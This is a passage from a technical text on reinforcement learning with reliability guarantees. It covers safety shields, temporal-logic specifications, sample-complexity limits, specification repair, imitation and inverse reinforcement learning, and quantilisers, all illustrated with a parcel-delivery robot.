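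Absolute rules are often impossible to satisfy. Every permitted route has some risk of a breakdown, so a shield that had to prevent all breakdowns would leave the parcel robot no route to take. The owner could instead allow any route with a risk of at most 5% per leg, but that permits SSS, whose overall risk of failure is 14%. Many existing shields for probabilistic safety similarly judge each action separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that such shields don't guarantee any overall level of safety.

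A better shield for the parcel robot would keep track of the robot's earlier choices. With a 10% limit on failures and the original 8-minute deadline, it would allow exactly one shortcut per delivery. That leaves RRS, RSR and SRR, which all succeed 94.1% of the time. The owner would know before training that any policy the robot learned would meet the requirement. But the shield would also block the coin-toss policy, which meets the same limit on average and earns more.

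Heck and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a robot starts half its runs at site A and half at site B. At each site it can act safely or take an action that certainly wrecks it, and the owner accepts a failure rate of up to 50%. A policy that takes the destructive action only at A meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only at B. A shield that leaves both policies unchanged has to allow the destructive action at both sites, so it also allows a policy that always fails. A safe shield must therefore block at least one of the two policies, although both are safe. Heck and colleagues construct shields that start out strict and gradually permit more while keeping the safety guarantee, but a permissive shield may need a large record of past situations and choices.

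These guarantees depend on the model, which a learner that can only sample the environment doesn't have at the start. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model that covers a range of possible transition probabilities and computes the shield from it. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent is safe with high confidence during both learning and use. The shield becomes less restrictive as the estimates improve. The paper also claims that its shield permits every policy that is safe in the learned model. Heck and colleagues prove this impossible for shields as they define them, so the two definitions must differ. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the policy together, so the agent has some protection while it collects data. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment,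 but its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned network estimates risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

If the model is wrong, a shield may work exactly as designed and still allow a policy that breaks the limit. In the roadworks example, the parcel robot's shield would still permit RRS, even though RRS would no longer meet the 10% limit on failures. Trial runs would reveal this, so a shielded policy needs testing too.

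Even a perfect safety shield can't make the robot deliver anything, because a safety rule only forbids bad events, and a robot that never leaves the depot satisfies it.

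## Stating the task as a logical specification

The parcel robot's owner also needs a way to require a delivery. A specification can do this because it formally defines which of all possible runs satisfy the task. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a designer who writes a reward has to decide both what the agent should accomplish and which numbers will help it learn. With a specification, the designer decides only what the agent should accomplish, and an algorithm generates the training signal.

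### From a sentence to a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such statements, which computer scientists first used to check the behaviour of computer systems. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the store". A designer joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds operators for time:

- G a ("always a") means that a holds now and at every later step.
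- F a ("eventually a") means that a holds now or at some later step.
- a U b ("a until b") means that b holds at some point and a holds at every step before it.
- X a ("next a") means that a holds at the next step.

Some standard control problems can be stated very briefly in this language. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write balancing a pole as G up and driving a car up a hill as F goal. Swinging a pendulum up and then keeping it there is F G up.

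Suppose the parcel robot now has to fetch each parcel from a store before taking it to the customer, and must never enter the yard. The formula is

F( store ∧ F customer ) ∧ G ¬yard.

The nesting sets the order of the two visits. The inner F applies from the moment the robot is at the store, so an earlier visit to the customer doesn't satisfy it. The formula still lets the robot visit the customer empty-handed first and come back later with the parcel. An owner can prevent this by adding ¬customer U store, which keeps the robot away from the customer until it has been to the store.

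### Giving the policy a memory

A program can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a simple machine that follows a run and changes state when something relevant happens. The parcel task needs four states, and the table shows where the automaton goes next from each.

| Current state | Robot at the store | Robot at the customer | Robot in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Loaded | Empty | Failed |
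| Loaded | Loaded | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton reaches Delivered and never enters Failed.

The robot needs the automaton as well, because its location alone doesn't determine what it should do next. Suppose the store and the customer are at opposite ends of a street and the robot starts in the middle. Under a fixed policy that depends only on location, the robot always turns the same way in the middle. If it turns towards the store, it fetches the parcel, comes back to the middle and turns towards the store again.

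The product construction solves this by treating the location and the automaton's state together as one state. The robot can then turn towards the store in (middle, Empty) and towards the customer in (middle, Loaded). Including the remaining time in the state similarly gave Farhi's driver a memory. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the construction works with sampling access alone. After each real step, the program checks which propositions are true and updates the automaton, so it never needs the transition probabilities.

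Combining the automaton with the environment enlarges the state space. A site with 500 locations and this automaton has at most 2,000 combined states, which is easy to handle. A robot that must visit ten places in any order needs an automaton with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each set of places it may already have visited.

### Turning progress into rewards

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward at each step, depending on its state and on what just happened in the environment. The simplest one for the parcel task outputs 1 when it moves from Loaded to Delivered, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step.

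A designer can also have the machine give rewards for partial progress, such as 0.5 for fetching the parcel and 0.5 for delivering it. This gives the robot earlier feedback, but training may then produce a policy that often fetches the parcel without delivering it, even when another policy would complete more deliveries.

Discounting can still favor a less reliable policy even if the machine gives reward only for the real goal. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with a small probability ε at each step, so it always succeeds eventually. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first action has the higher expected discounted reward whenever ε is below about 1%.

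A discount factor closer to 1 would correct this case, but a smaller ε would bring the problem back. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine works for every set of transition probabilities, and neither does any other discounted reward that depends on the history of the run. A suitable discount factor exists for each environment, but choosing it requires knowing the transition probabilities.

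Averaging the reward per step over an endless run avoids the problem for "eventually" and "always", but not for every formula. Alur and colleagues prove that if a robot must keep returning to a charging point forever, no single machine written in terms of the propositions gives the right answer in all environments. One visit every million steps satisfies the formula as well as frequent visits do, but such rare visits barely change the average reward.

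### Learning one subtask at a time

Rewards that arrive only at the end make long tasks slow to learn. SpectRL, a specification language for reinforcement learning, makes it easy to divide such tasks. It has four constructions: reach a region, do a task while staying within a safe region, do one task and then another, or do either of two tasks. In SpectRL, the parcel task is

( achieve store ; achieve customer ) ensuring not yard.

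Any SpectRL specification can be drawn as a graph. Each vertex is a region, and each edge is the subtask of getting the robot from one region to the next without leaving the safe area. The DiRL algorithm trains a separate policy for each edge and estimates how often that policy succeeds. It then looks for the path with the highest product of success probabilities.

Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate this with a warehouse in which a robot must visit one of two corners before going to region B. One corner has no direct path to B. A learner that receives the same reward for reaching either corner may settle on the wrong one. DiRL avoids this by evaluating whole paths. If the robot reaches the bad corner 99% of the time but gets from there to B only 10% of the time, that path succeeds about 10% of the time. If the robot completes each edge of the path through the other corner 90% of the time,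 that path succeeds 81% of the time.

The edges depend on one another, because a policy for the second subtask has to start wherever the first one leaves the robot. DiRL therefore works outwards from the start, like Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It first finds a good way to reach a region, then uses the places where the robot arrives as starting points for the next policies. This heuristic may miss the best overall policy, but it learned a simulated pick-and-place task with fewer than 400,000 samples and outperformed earlier methods on that task.

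Dividing the task into subtasks helps with training but increases the number of runs needed for a final test. If a task has four subtasks and the user requires an overall success rate of 0.9, each subtask could be held to 0.974, since 0.974⁴ is about 0.9. Certifying all four at 95% joint confidence takes 167 failure-free runs for each, or 668 in total. Testing the complete task takes only 29 failure-free runs, and it doesn't require assuming that each subtask was tested from the right starting points.

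### Why some formulas defeat every learner

Logicians call a formula finitary if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. "The robot stays out of the yard for the next 100 steps" is finitary, because nothing that happens after those steps can affect whether it is true. "Eventually reach the customer" isn't finitary, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive later. "Always stay out of the yard" isn't either, because a robot that has stayed out so far may still enter.

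Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for all environments if and only if the formula is finitary. The guarantee requires that the number of samples depend only on the size of the environment, ε and δ. At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists for "always" and "eventually" formulas.

The argument uses two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. In both, a robot faces a door with two buttons, one correct and one wrong. Each press of the correct button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the wrong button locks it permanently with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing. The correct button is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other. A robot that knows which button is correct can open the door with certainty by pressing it until the door opens.

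Suppose p is one in a million and the robot practises with 100,000 presses. The probability that it ever sees a button do anything is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

The other 90.5% of the time, it has learned nothing about the buttons and can only guess. So in at least one of the two environments, its chance of ending up with a near-optimal policy is at most 0.095 + 0.905/2, or about 55%.

More practice helps only if the robot knows how much is enough. To be near-optimal with probability 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

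N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.05 and p = one in a million, that is 2.3 million. If p is one in a billion, it is 2.3 billion. A robot that doesn't know p can't choose a sufficient N in advance. Yang and colleagues show that every formula that isn't finitary has a pair of environments like this. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that the problem isn't just one of efficiency, because even an astronomically large sample size wouldn't be enough if it depended only on the number of states and actions, ε and δ.

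Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on such an environment, with p ranging from 0.1 to 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time. Someone who watched a run without knowing p couldn't tell how many more samples the algorithm needed.

The theorem is about near-optimality, so a user who only wants to know a policy's reliability can sometimes do without it. For an "eventually" formula, the user can run the policy repeatedly for a chosen length of time and count how often it reaches the goal. A lower bound on that success rate is also a lower bound on the probability of ever reaching the goal, since later arrivals can only add to it. This doesn't work for "always" formulas. A robot that must stay out of the yard, but has a one-in-a-million chance of entering it at each step, would have about a 94% chance of passing a test of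 600 runs of 100 steps each, yet it would be certain to enter the yard eventually.

### Deadlines, rare events and limits

The easiest solution is to set a deadline, which makes the formula finitary. Existing PAC algorithms then apply, with a reward of 1 if the robot satisfies the formula in time and 0 otherwise. Long deadlines are awkward to write in plain LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 parts. SpectRL and similar languages can express them more briefly.

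A deadline changes the task, sometimes for the better. If the robot at the door has only 1,000 presses, even pressing the right button every time opens the door in just 0.1% of runs. Every policy's success probability is within 0.001 of the best, so the robot doesn't need to learn which button is right. The user can also learn from trial runs that the robot rarely gets through. For a delivery robot, this is more useful than knowing that it would succeed after a million attempts.

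Discounting has a similar effect but gives a less meaningful figure. With a reward of 1 for opening the door and a discount factor of 0.99, the right button is worth about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0. A learner can press either and be near-optimal, because success in the distant future counts for almost nothing. Some researchers have built this preference for early events into the logic. The resulting formulas are easier to learn, but their values are no longer the probabilities of completing the original task.

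Another solution is to know p_min, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Suppose an engineer knows that any button with an effect works at least 1% of the time. After 299 presses with no effect, the robot can conclude with 95% confidence that the button does nothing. This is the same calculation as the no-failure rule for p = 0.99. With a p_min of one in a million, the robot would need about 3 million presses. An engineer may know p_min for a simulator or a communication protocol with built-in random choices. It is much harder to justify for a physical robot, whose rarest faults may be ones nobody has thought of.

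*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the recurrence time T. Nearly every run ends up in a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. With probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state in such a group twice after T steps. The first T steps of a run therefore usually show how it will behave for ever.

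Their algorithm builds a model of the environment from samples. In this model, any action the algorithm hasn't tried often enough leads straight to success, so the model's best policy keeps leading the algorithm to such actions. The algorithm stops when it can no longer reach any of them. Its policy is then within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

A user who knows p_min but not T can use the bound

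T ≤ 2|S| × ln(ε/2) / ln( 1 − p_min^|S| ),

where |S| is the number of states. This bound grows exponentially with the number of states. In the gridworld that Perez and colleagues tested, a robot has to visit two squares again and again without falling into a trap. Paired with its automaton, this environment has 12 states, and its recurrence time is 19 steps. The smallest transition probability is 0.2, so the bound gives about 22 billion steps. Knowing p_min is enough for a theorem here, but it wouldn't give a usable algorithm.

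Even with the true value of T, the formula requires about 71 million samples of every action in every state for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Running the program for about 40 minutes guaranteed, with 90% confidence, that the policy's success probability was within 0.3 of the best possible. Perez and colleagues never saw the program return a suboptimal policy, so the formula probably requires far more samples than necessary.

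An algorithm can also guess p_min and keep lowering the guess. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues do this for tasks of the form "eventually reach the target". In stage k, their algorithm assumes that p_min is 1/2ᵏ and sets both ε and δ to the same value. If the real p_min is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 on, and each of those stages has a PAC guarantee.

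Because ε shrinks, with probability 1 there is a stage after which the algorithm returns only optimal policies. An environment with finitely many states has finitely many fixed policies, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once ε is smaller than this gap, any near-optimal policy must be optimal. The permitted error probabilities, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

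The user doesn't know which stage that is. It depends on p_min and the gap, and the general bound on the gap is extremely small. For an environment with four states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of one tenth, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, so the theory guarantees optimal policies only from stage 78.

In practice, the policies improved much faster. Palasamudram and colleagues tried the algorithm on nine standard benchmarks and found that the policy settled by stage 2 in the median case. But on Dining Philosophers, a classic model of processes that share resources, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16. The policy was therefore optimal for many stages before the bounds could confirm that it was good. The researchers could recognise it as optimal because they already knew the correct answers for the benchmarks.

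Palasamudram and colleagues report that the best achievable success probability on another benchmark, Zeroconf, is 0, so a learned policy that scored 0 counted as optimal.

### Repairing a vague specification

Even a correct, finitary formula may give an algorithm too little guidance. A goal region may include a room that the robot can't leave, or the next region may be so far away that the robot rarely reaches it by chance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that looks for such problems and rewrites the specification.

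AutoSpec works together with an algorithm that learns over a SpectRL graph, such as DiRL. When the policy for an edge doesn't succeed often enough, AutoSpec samples runs of that policy and tries four repairs in turn:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and adds places where the robot failed to the forbidden area.
2. It inserts a waypoint near the midpoints of successful runs.
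3. It separates the starting points that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps only the good ones.
4. It looks for a detour through another region in the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the program's rewritten specification also satisfies the original. A lower bound on the probability of satisfying the rewritten specification is therefore also valid for the original, so the user can let the program rewrite the task without having to check its changes.

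They tested the repairs separately in simulated buildings with several rooms:

| Problem | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal region includes a blocked room | Smaller target region | 15% | 85% |
| Shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Larger forbidden area | 30% | 75% |
| Route is long and crosses several rooms | Waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points can't reach the goal | Fewer starting points | 40% | 80% |

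The improvement in the last row is real if the region is an intermediate stop, because an earlier policy can learn to arrive in its good part. But if runs begin in the region and the robot can't choose where, some runs will still begin in the bad part. If half of all runs begin there and fail, an 80% success rate on the other half gives 40% overall.

In a building with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0% to about 60%. When the researchers randomised the walls and the positions of the regions, the success rate rose from about 20% to about 60%, and the average training time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. These gains are large, but the success rates are still far below the 99% threshold, which the researchers deliberately set high to trigger repairs. Each overall success rate was calculated by multiplying the rates on separate edges, each estimated from 1,000 runs. A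 test of the complete task would be better evidence.

AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. It couldn't repair the 100-room specification when used with LSTS, another learning algorithm, because LSTS spread its exploration over the whole graph and never completed some of the edges. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a repair will be useful. A specification that no run can satisfy still implies the original, since no run can be a counterexample. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that a perfect repair program can't exist, because in environments with continuous states it is impossible in general even to decide whether a given policy meets a reachability requirement.

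### Wrong formulas and wrong labels

None of this helps if the original formula doesn't describe the task the user intends. A designer can misplace an operator as easily as misjudge a reward, and a policy that satisfies the wrong formula 99% of the time may be useless.

One advantage of a formula is that people can test it before training. The designer writes a few short runs, decides which should pass, and compares those decisions with the formula's results. The table does this for three attempts at "fetch the parcel, then deliver it", leaving out the yard. The robot stays where it is after its last visit.

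| Run | F store ∧ F customer | G( store → F customer ) | F( store ∧ F customer ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store, then customer | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Customer, then store | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Never leaves the depot | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The first formula ignores the order of the visits. The second requires a delivery after any visit to the store, so a robot that never goes there satisfies it. Only the third gives the right result on all three runs. Three runs can't show that a formula is right in general, but these expose both mistakes. When a reward sums many small terms, it is harder to tell from a single run whether the total is correct, because no set value separates success from failure.

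Another advantage Alur and colleagues mention is that someone else can independently check whether a finished policy satisfies the formula, using trial runs or, as a later section explains, a mathematical proof. The check doesn't depend on the reward machine or the subtask graph used in training, so errors in those may produce a poor policy but can't make it pass.

The check depends on the labels, which mark the propositions judged true at each step. Jothimurugan and colleagues state that their methods assume correct labels, and that this assumption is common in the field. It is usually safe in a simulator, but a real robot has to use a camera or a weight sensor to detect whether a parcel is on board, and the result will sometimes be wrong.

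Such a false reading moves the automaton from Empty to Loaded. The robot then sets off for the customer with nothing to deliver, and the run counts as a success when it arrives. A sensor that makes this mistake once in 1,000 steps will make it in about 10% of runs in which the robot spends 100 steps without a parcel.

The user can allow for label errors by measuring how often they change the verdict. If the recorded passes give a lower bound of 0.95 on the probability of passing, and at most 4% of all runs are failures mislabeled as passes, the true success probability is at least 0.91. The 4% must come from checked runs of the finished policy, because the policy may learn new ways to fool the sensor during training, and an earlier measurement would miss them.

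## Learning from demonstrations

Some tasks are easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* gives the example of gripping a wet cup, which most people can do without being able to write a formula for how firmly to grip. Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a person or a trusted system doing the task. It could be a quick way to get a policy whose reliability is known. If an owner knows that a driver delivers 94% of parcels on time, a policy that drives the same way should deliver about 94% too, although it is hard to show that the policy does drive the same way.

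### Copying actions

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. It treats each recorded state as a question and the demonstrator's action as the answer, and it trains a network to minimise the sum of

−ln π(a|s)

over all recorded pairs of state s and action a. This sum is the log loss. It is small when the network gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. Training needs no reward and no trial runs.

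The training data come from states that the demonstrator visited, but once the policy is in control, its own actions determine what it observes next. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of a wrong action at each step in familiar states. The probability that a 100-step run contains at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

After an error, the policy may reach a state that no demonstrator visited. For example, a car may have two wheels on the verge when every recording shows it in the middle of the lane. The training data doesn't limit the policy's error rate in such states.

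Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the standard bound on the damage. Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy's average error rate in the demonstrator's states is ε. The probability that the first error happens at step t is at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. In the worst case, every remaining step then costs 1, which adds at most T. Summing over all the steps gives T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T), and the sum in brackets is Tε, so

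cost of the clone ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

Over T = 100 steps, with an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step, the clone may incur up to 10 extra units of cost. The average extra cost is about 4.9 if every step after the first error also goes wrong, and 0.1 if each error affects only its own step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to examples in which the extra cost grows with the square of T.

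The bound is smaller when the criterion is success, because a failed run counts as one failure however early it goes wrong. The same argument then gives a bound of Tε, or 0.1 in this example, so a clone of the 94% driver would succeed at least 84% of the time.

### Letting the learner drive

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the demonstrator's advice in the states that the learner itself reaches. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

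1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's runs.
2. Let this policy drive, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data, and return to step 2.

At the end, the user keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove a bound that grows in proportion to T. Let ε now be the policy's error rate in the states that it visits itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Imagine a run in which the policy controls the first t steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. Handing one more step to the policy changes the outcome only if the two disagree there, and it then costs at most u. Handing over all T steps one at a time gives

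cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + uTε.

If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake at a cost of 5, the bound for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 is 0.5 instead of 10. For a success criterion, u is the largest increase in the probability of failure that one mistake can cause. If a mistake can be fatal, u is 1 and the bound is Tε, no better than for cloning. If a mistake raises the probability of failure by at most 5 percentage points, the bound is 0.005 with the same T and ε.

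The full theorem guarantees that some policy in DAgger's sequence achieves nearly this bound, with ε replaced by the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. With finite data, the guarantee requires on the order of u²T² ln(1/δ) iterations, which is about 750,000 in the example with u = 5, ignoring constants. DAgger needed far fewer iterations to beat earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros. But a person has to label the states the learner visits. An unfinished policy also has to drive, which may be unacceptable on a real road.

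### Counting runs instead of steps

For over a decade, these bounds suggested that cloning was inherently worse than DAgger on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that much of the gap came from the analysis. They count the runs in which the learner ever disagrees with the expert, rather than the steps at which it disagrees.

Suppose the demonstrator drives while the learner only names the action it would take. Until the first disagreement, the run is the same as if the learner were driving. The probability that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whoever drives, so unfamiliar states after the first error don't affect it. Foster and colleagues prove that minimising the log loss reduces this probability in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the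 same state, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R × ln(2K/δ) / n.

R is the largest possible total reward and K is the number of policies the learner can represent. The number of steps doesn't appear. A longer run contains more examples, which reduce the error rate per step if one network handles every step. The older analysis took the error rate per step as fixed and multiplied it by the length of the run.

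If success earns a reward of 1, R is 1. For a million candidate policies at 95% confidence, the formula requires 2,801 demonstrations to keep the clone's success probability within five percentage points of the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues prove that without further assumptions about the policies, even a learner that can question the demonstrator can't in general improve on this bound. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs didn't widen the gap between clone and demonstrator.

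The result requires a demonstrator that does not act at random. If it acts partly at random, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The learner's set of policies must also include the demonstrator's, and the learner must be able to match the demonstrator's actions exactly. Later work has studied what happens when one of these last two conditions fails.

### When longer runs still hurt

A robot may lack a sense that its demonstrator relied on, or its network may be too small to represent what the demonstrator does. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that error then grows with the number of steps again. Even if some available policy is close to the demonstrator, cloning may return one whose squared distance from the demonstrator is larger by a factor proportional to the number of steps. They prove that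 no loss that adds up errors step by step can avoid this factor, including the losses used in interactive methods. A different estimator avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. Some error remains in any case, because neither a better algorithm nor more computing power can make a policy class represent a demonstrator it doesn't contain (*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, 2025).

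Interaction with the demonstrator can help in this situation if the learner copies something simpler than the actions. For example, a driver may choose between two equally good roads by a complicated habit that a small network can't reproduce and doesn't need to. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that only has to represent how much reward the demonstrator would expect after each action. In simulations with ten rounds of questions, its advantage over cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. The guarantee is far from practical, though, because for 100 steps, a total reward of at most 1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, it requires a number of questions of order 10¹⁴, ignoring logarithms and constants.

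Exact matching fails for robots with continuous actions, because a cloned steering angle is always slightly off. If deviations grow by 10% per step, an error of 1 millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially like this even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's corrections would destabilise the other system, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy either demonstrator. In a simulation of such a system, a controller that did nothing eventually performed better than every learned policy.

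The theorem covers smooth policies that react to each state separately, with at most some constant random noise. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) analyses two common ways round it. If the system is stable by itself, like a robot arm whose motors hold a commanded position, the policy can carry out several planned actions before it observes the state again. If the system isn't stable, a program can add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during some of the recorded runs, so that the data include recoveries from small errors. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as DAgger-style methods, without anyone having to label the learner's states.

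### Checking a clone against fresh demonstrations

An owner can avoid most of these theoretical conditions by testing the clone, and recordings may be enough for the test. Suppose the clone always takes the same action in the same state. The owner takes demonstrations that were not used in training and counts those that succeeded and in which the clone would have taken the recorded action at every step. The clone would produce each of these runs with at least the probability that the demonstrator did, so its success probability is at least the probability that a demonstration is such a run.

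If 299 fresh demonstrations all qualify, the no-failure rule for trial runs gives a lower bound of 0.99 at 95% confidence, although the clone has never driven. This also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. If too few qualify, the owner can add the fresh demonstrations to the training data, retrain and test again on new ones, as long as δ is divided among all the tests.

The bound can be very pessimistic. A clone that disagrees with the demonstrator on 0.1% of steps will disagree at least once in about 9.5% of 100-step demonstrations, so the bound can't exceed about 0.905, even if every disagreement is harmless. The bound is also useless for continuous actions, which almost never match exactly. In those cases, the owner has to test the clone by running it.

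### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner looks for a reward that explains the demonstrated actions and then maximises that reward. The reward can be useful where copying the actions isn't, for example if a road closes and the robot has to find another way.

But many rewards explain the same behaviour. The all-zero reward in Wen's argument is one of them, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto note, and others remain even if we rule it out. Suppose the parcel robot's driver chooses RRS, with two legs on the main road and one shortcut, and wants to maximise the value of an on-time delivery minus the planned minutes. With the yard closed, RRS is the best plan whenever a delivery is worth more than about 48 minutes, so the driver's choice doesn't reveal whether it is worth 50 minutes or 5,000.

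Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a guarantee that doesn't require the true reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes spent and kerbs hit. If μᵢ(π) is the expected total of feature i under policy π and wᵢ is its unknown weight, then

J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π).

If the absolute differences between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature totals add up to at most ε, and every reward weight lies between −1 and 1, then their expected returns differ by at most ε (McGill University slides, 2024). This holds for any such weights, so the learner doesn't need to know the correct ones.

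The algorithm starts with any policy. It then finds the weights that make the demonstrator outperform all the policies found so far by the largest margin, trains a policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes few iterations and that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, even if the learner never finds that reward.

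A reward that is linear in the features may still leave out the success criterion. Suppose the features are arrivals and planned minutes. A robot that tosses a coin between RRR and RSS matches the driver almost perfectly:

| Policy | Arrival probability | Average planned minutes | Success within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's plan, RRS | 0.941 | 7 | 0.941 |
| Coin toss between RRR and RSS | 0.942 | 7 | 0.449 |

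The coin-toss robot is late in half its runs, which cannot be detected from any weighting of average arrivals and average minutes. To protect reliability, the designer has to include a feature that equals 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 otherwise. If the robot's average for this feature is within 0.02 of the driver's, its probability of delivering on time is within two percentage points of the driver's.

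Many policies may match the same features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* selects a unique distribution over behaviour, the one that matches the features and adds as few assumptions as possible beyond that. It keeps the same performance guarantee, but it doesn't improve the features themselves.

### How many demonstrations are enough

The demonstrator's feature totals are averages over recorded runs, so they contain sampling error. According to other University of Toronto slides, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not on the number of states. If each feature total lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply that 1,199 demonstrations are enough to estimate ten totals to within 0.05 at 95% joint confidence, and 1,337 are enough for twenty. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the resulting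 error in the return is also at most 0.05.

Fewer demonstrations may be enough if the user assumes a model of how the demonstrator makes choices. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a probability for each possible reward and raises the probabilities of those that explain the demonstrations well. The user can then draw many rewards from the updated distribution and calculate how much a given policy would lose under each one, compared with the best policy for that reward. With 95% probability, the policy's loss is at most the 95th percentile of these calculated losses. The user can stop collecting demonstrations when this bound is small enough.

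In the parcel example, RRS is best if a delivery is worth more than 48 minutes, and otherwise SSS is best. Suppose the owner initially considers the two cases equally likely and assumes that the driver picks the better plan 90% of the time. After one demonstration of RRS, the probability that RRS is best is 90%. After two, it is 98.8%, so the 95% bound on the loss from using RRS is zero, even though the owner still doesn't know what a delivery is worth.

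This confidence depends on how often the driver is assumed to pick the better plan. If the true rate is only 60%, two demonstrations justify a probability of 69%, and reaching 95% takes eight demonstrations of RRS in a row. The 95% is also a degree of belief that depends on the starting probabilities, unlike the confidence level of a trial-run bound, which holds whatever the true success rate is. A small loss also doesn't guarantee high reliability, since even the best plan may often fail.

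### Staying close to the demonstrator

A user may want a policy to earn more reward than the demonstrator without behaving very differently. One way is to subtract a penalty for divergence and maximise

J(π) − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is a clone of the demonstrator and the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities of whole runs. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event changes by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the change in success probability to ten percentage points in either direction. Over 100 steps, that allows an average divergence of only 0.0002 per step.

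This limit is weak for rare events. If the demonstrator causes an accident in 0.1% of runs, a policy with a divergence of just 0.014 can cause an accident in 1% of runs.

A quantiliser limits rare events more directly. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a demonstrator would make, ranks the plans by estimated reward and picks one at random from the best fraction q. In practice, a program could draw 1,000 plans from a clone and choose at random among the 100 with the highest estimated reward. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

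probability of harm ≤ probability of harm under the demonstrator / q.

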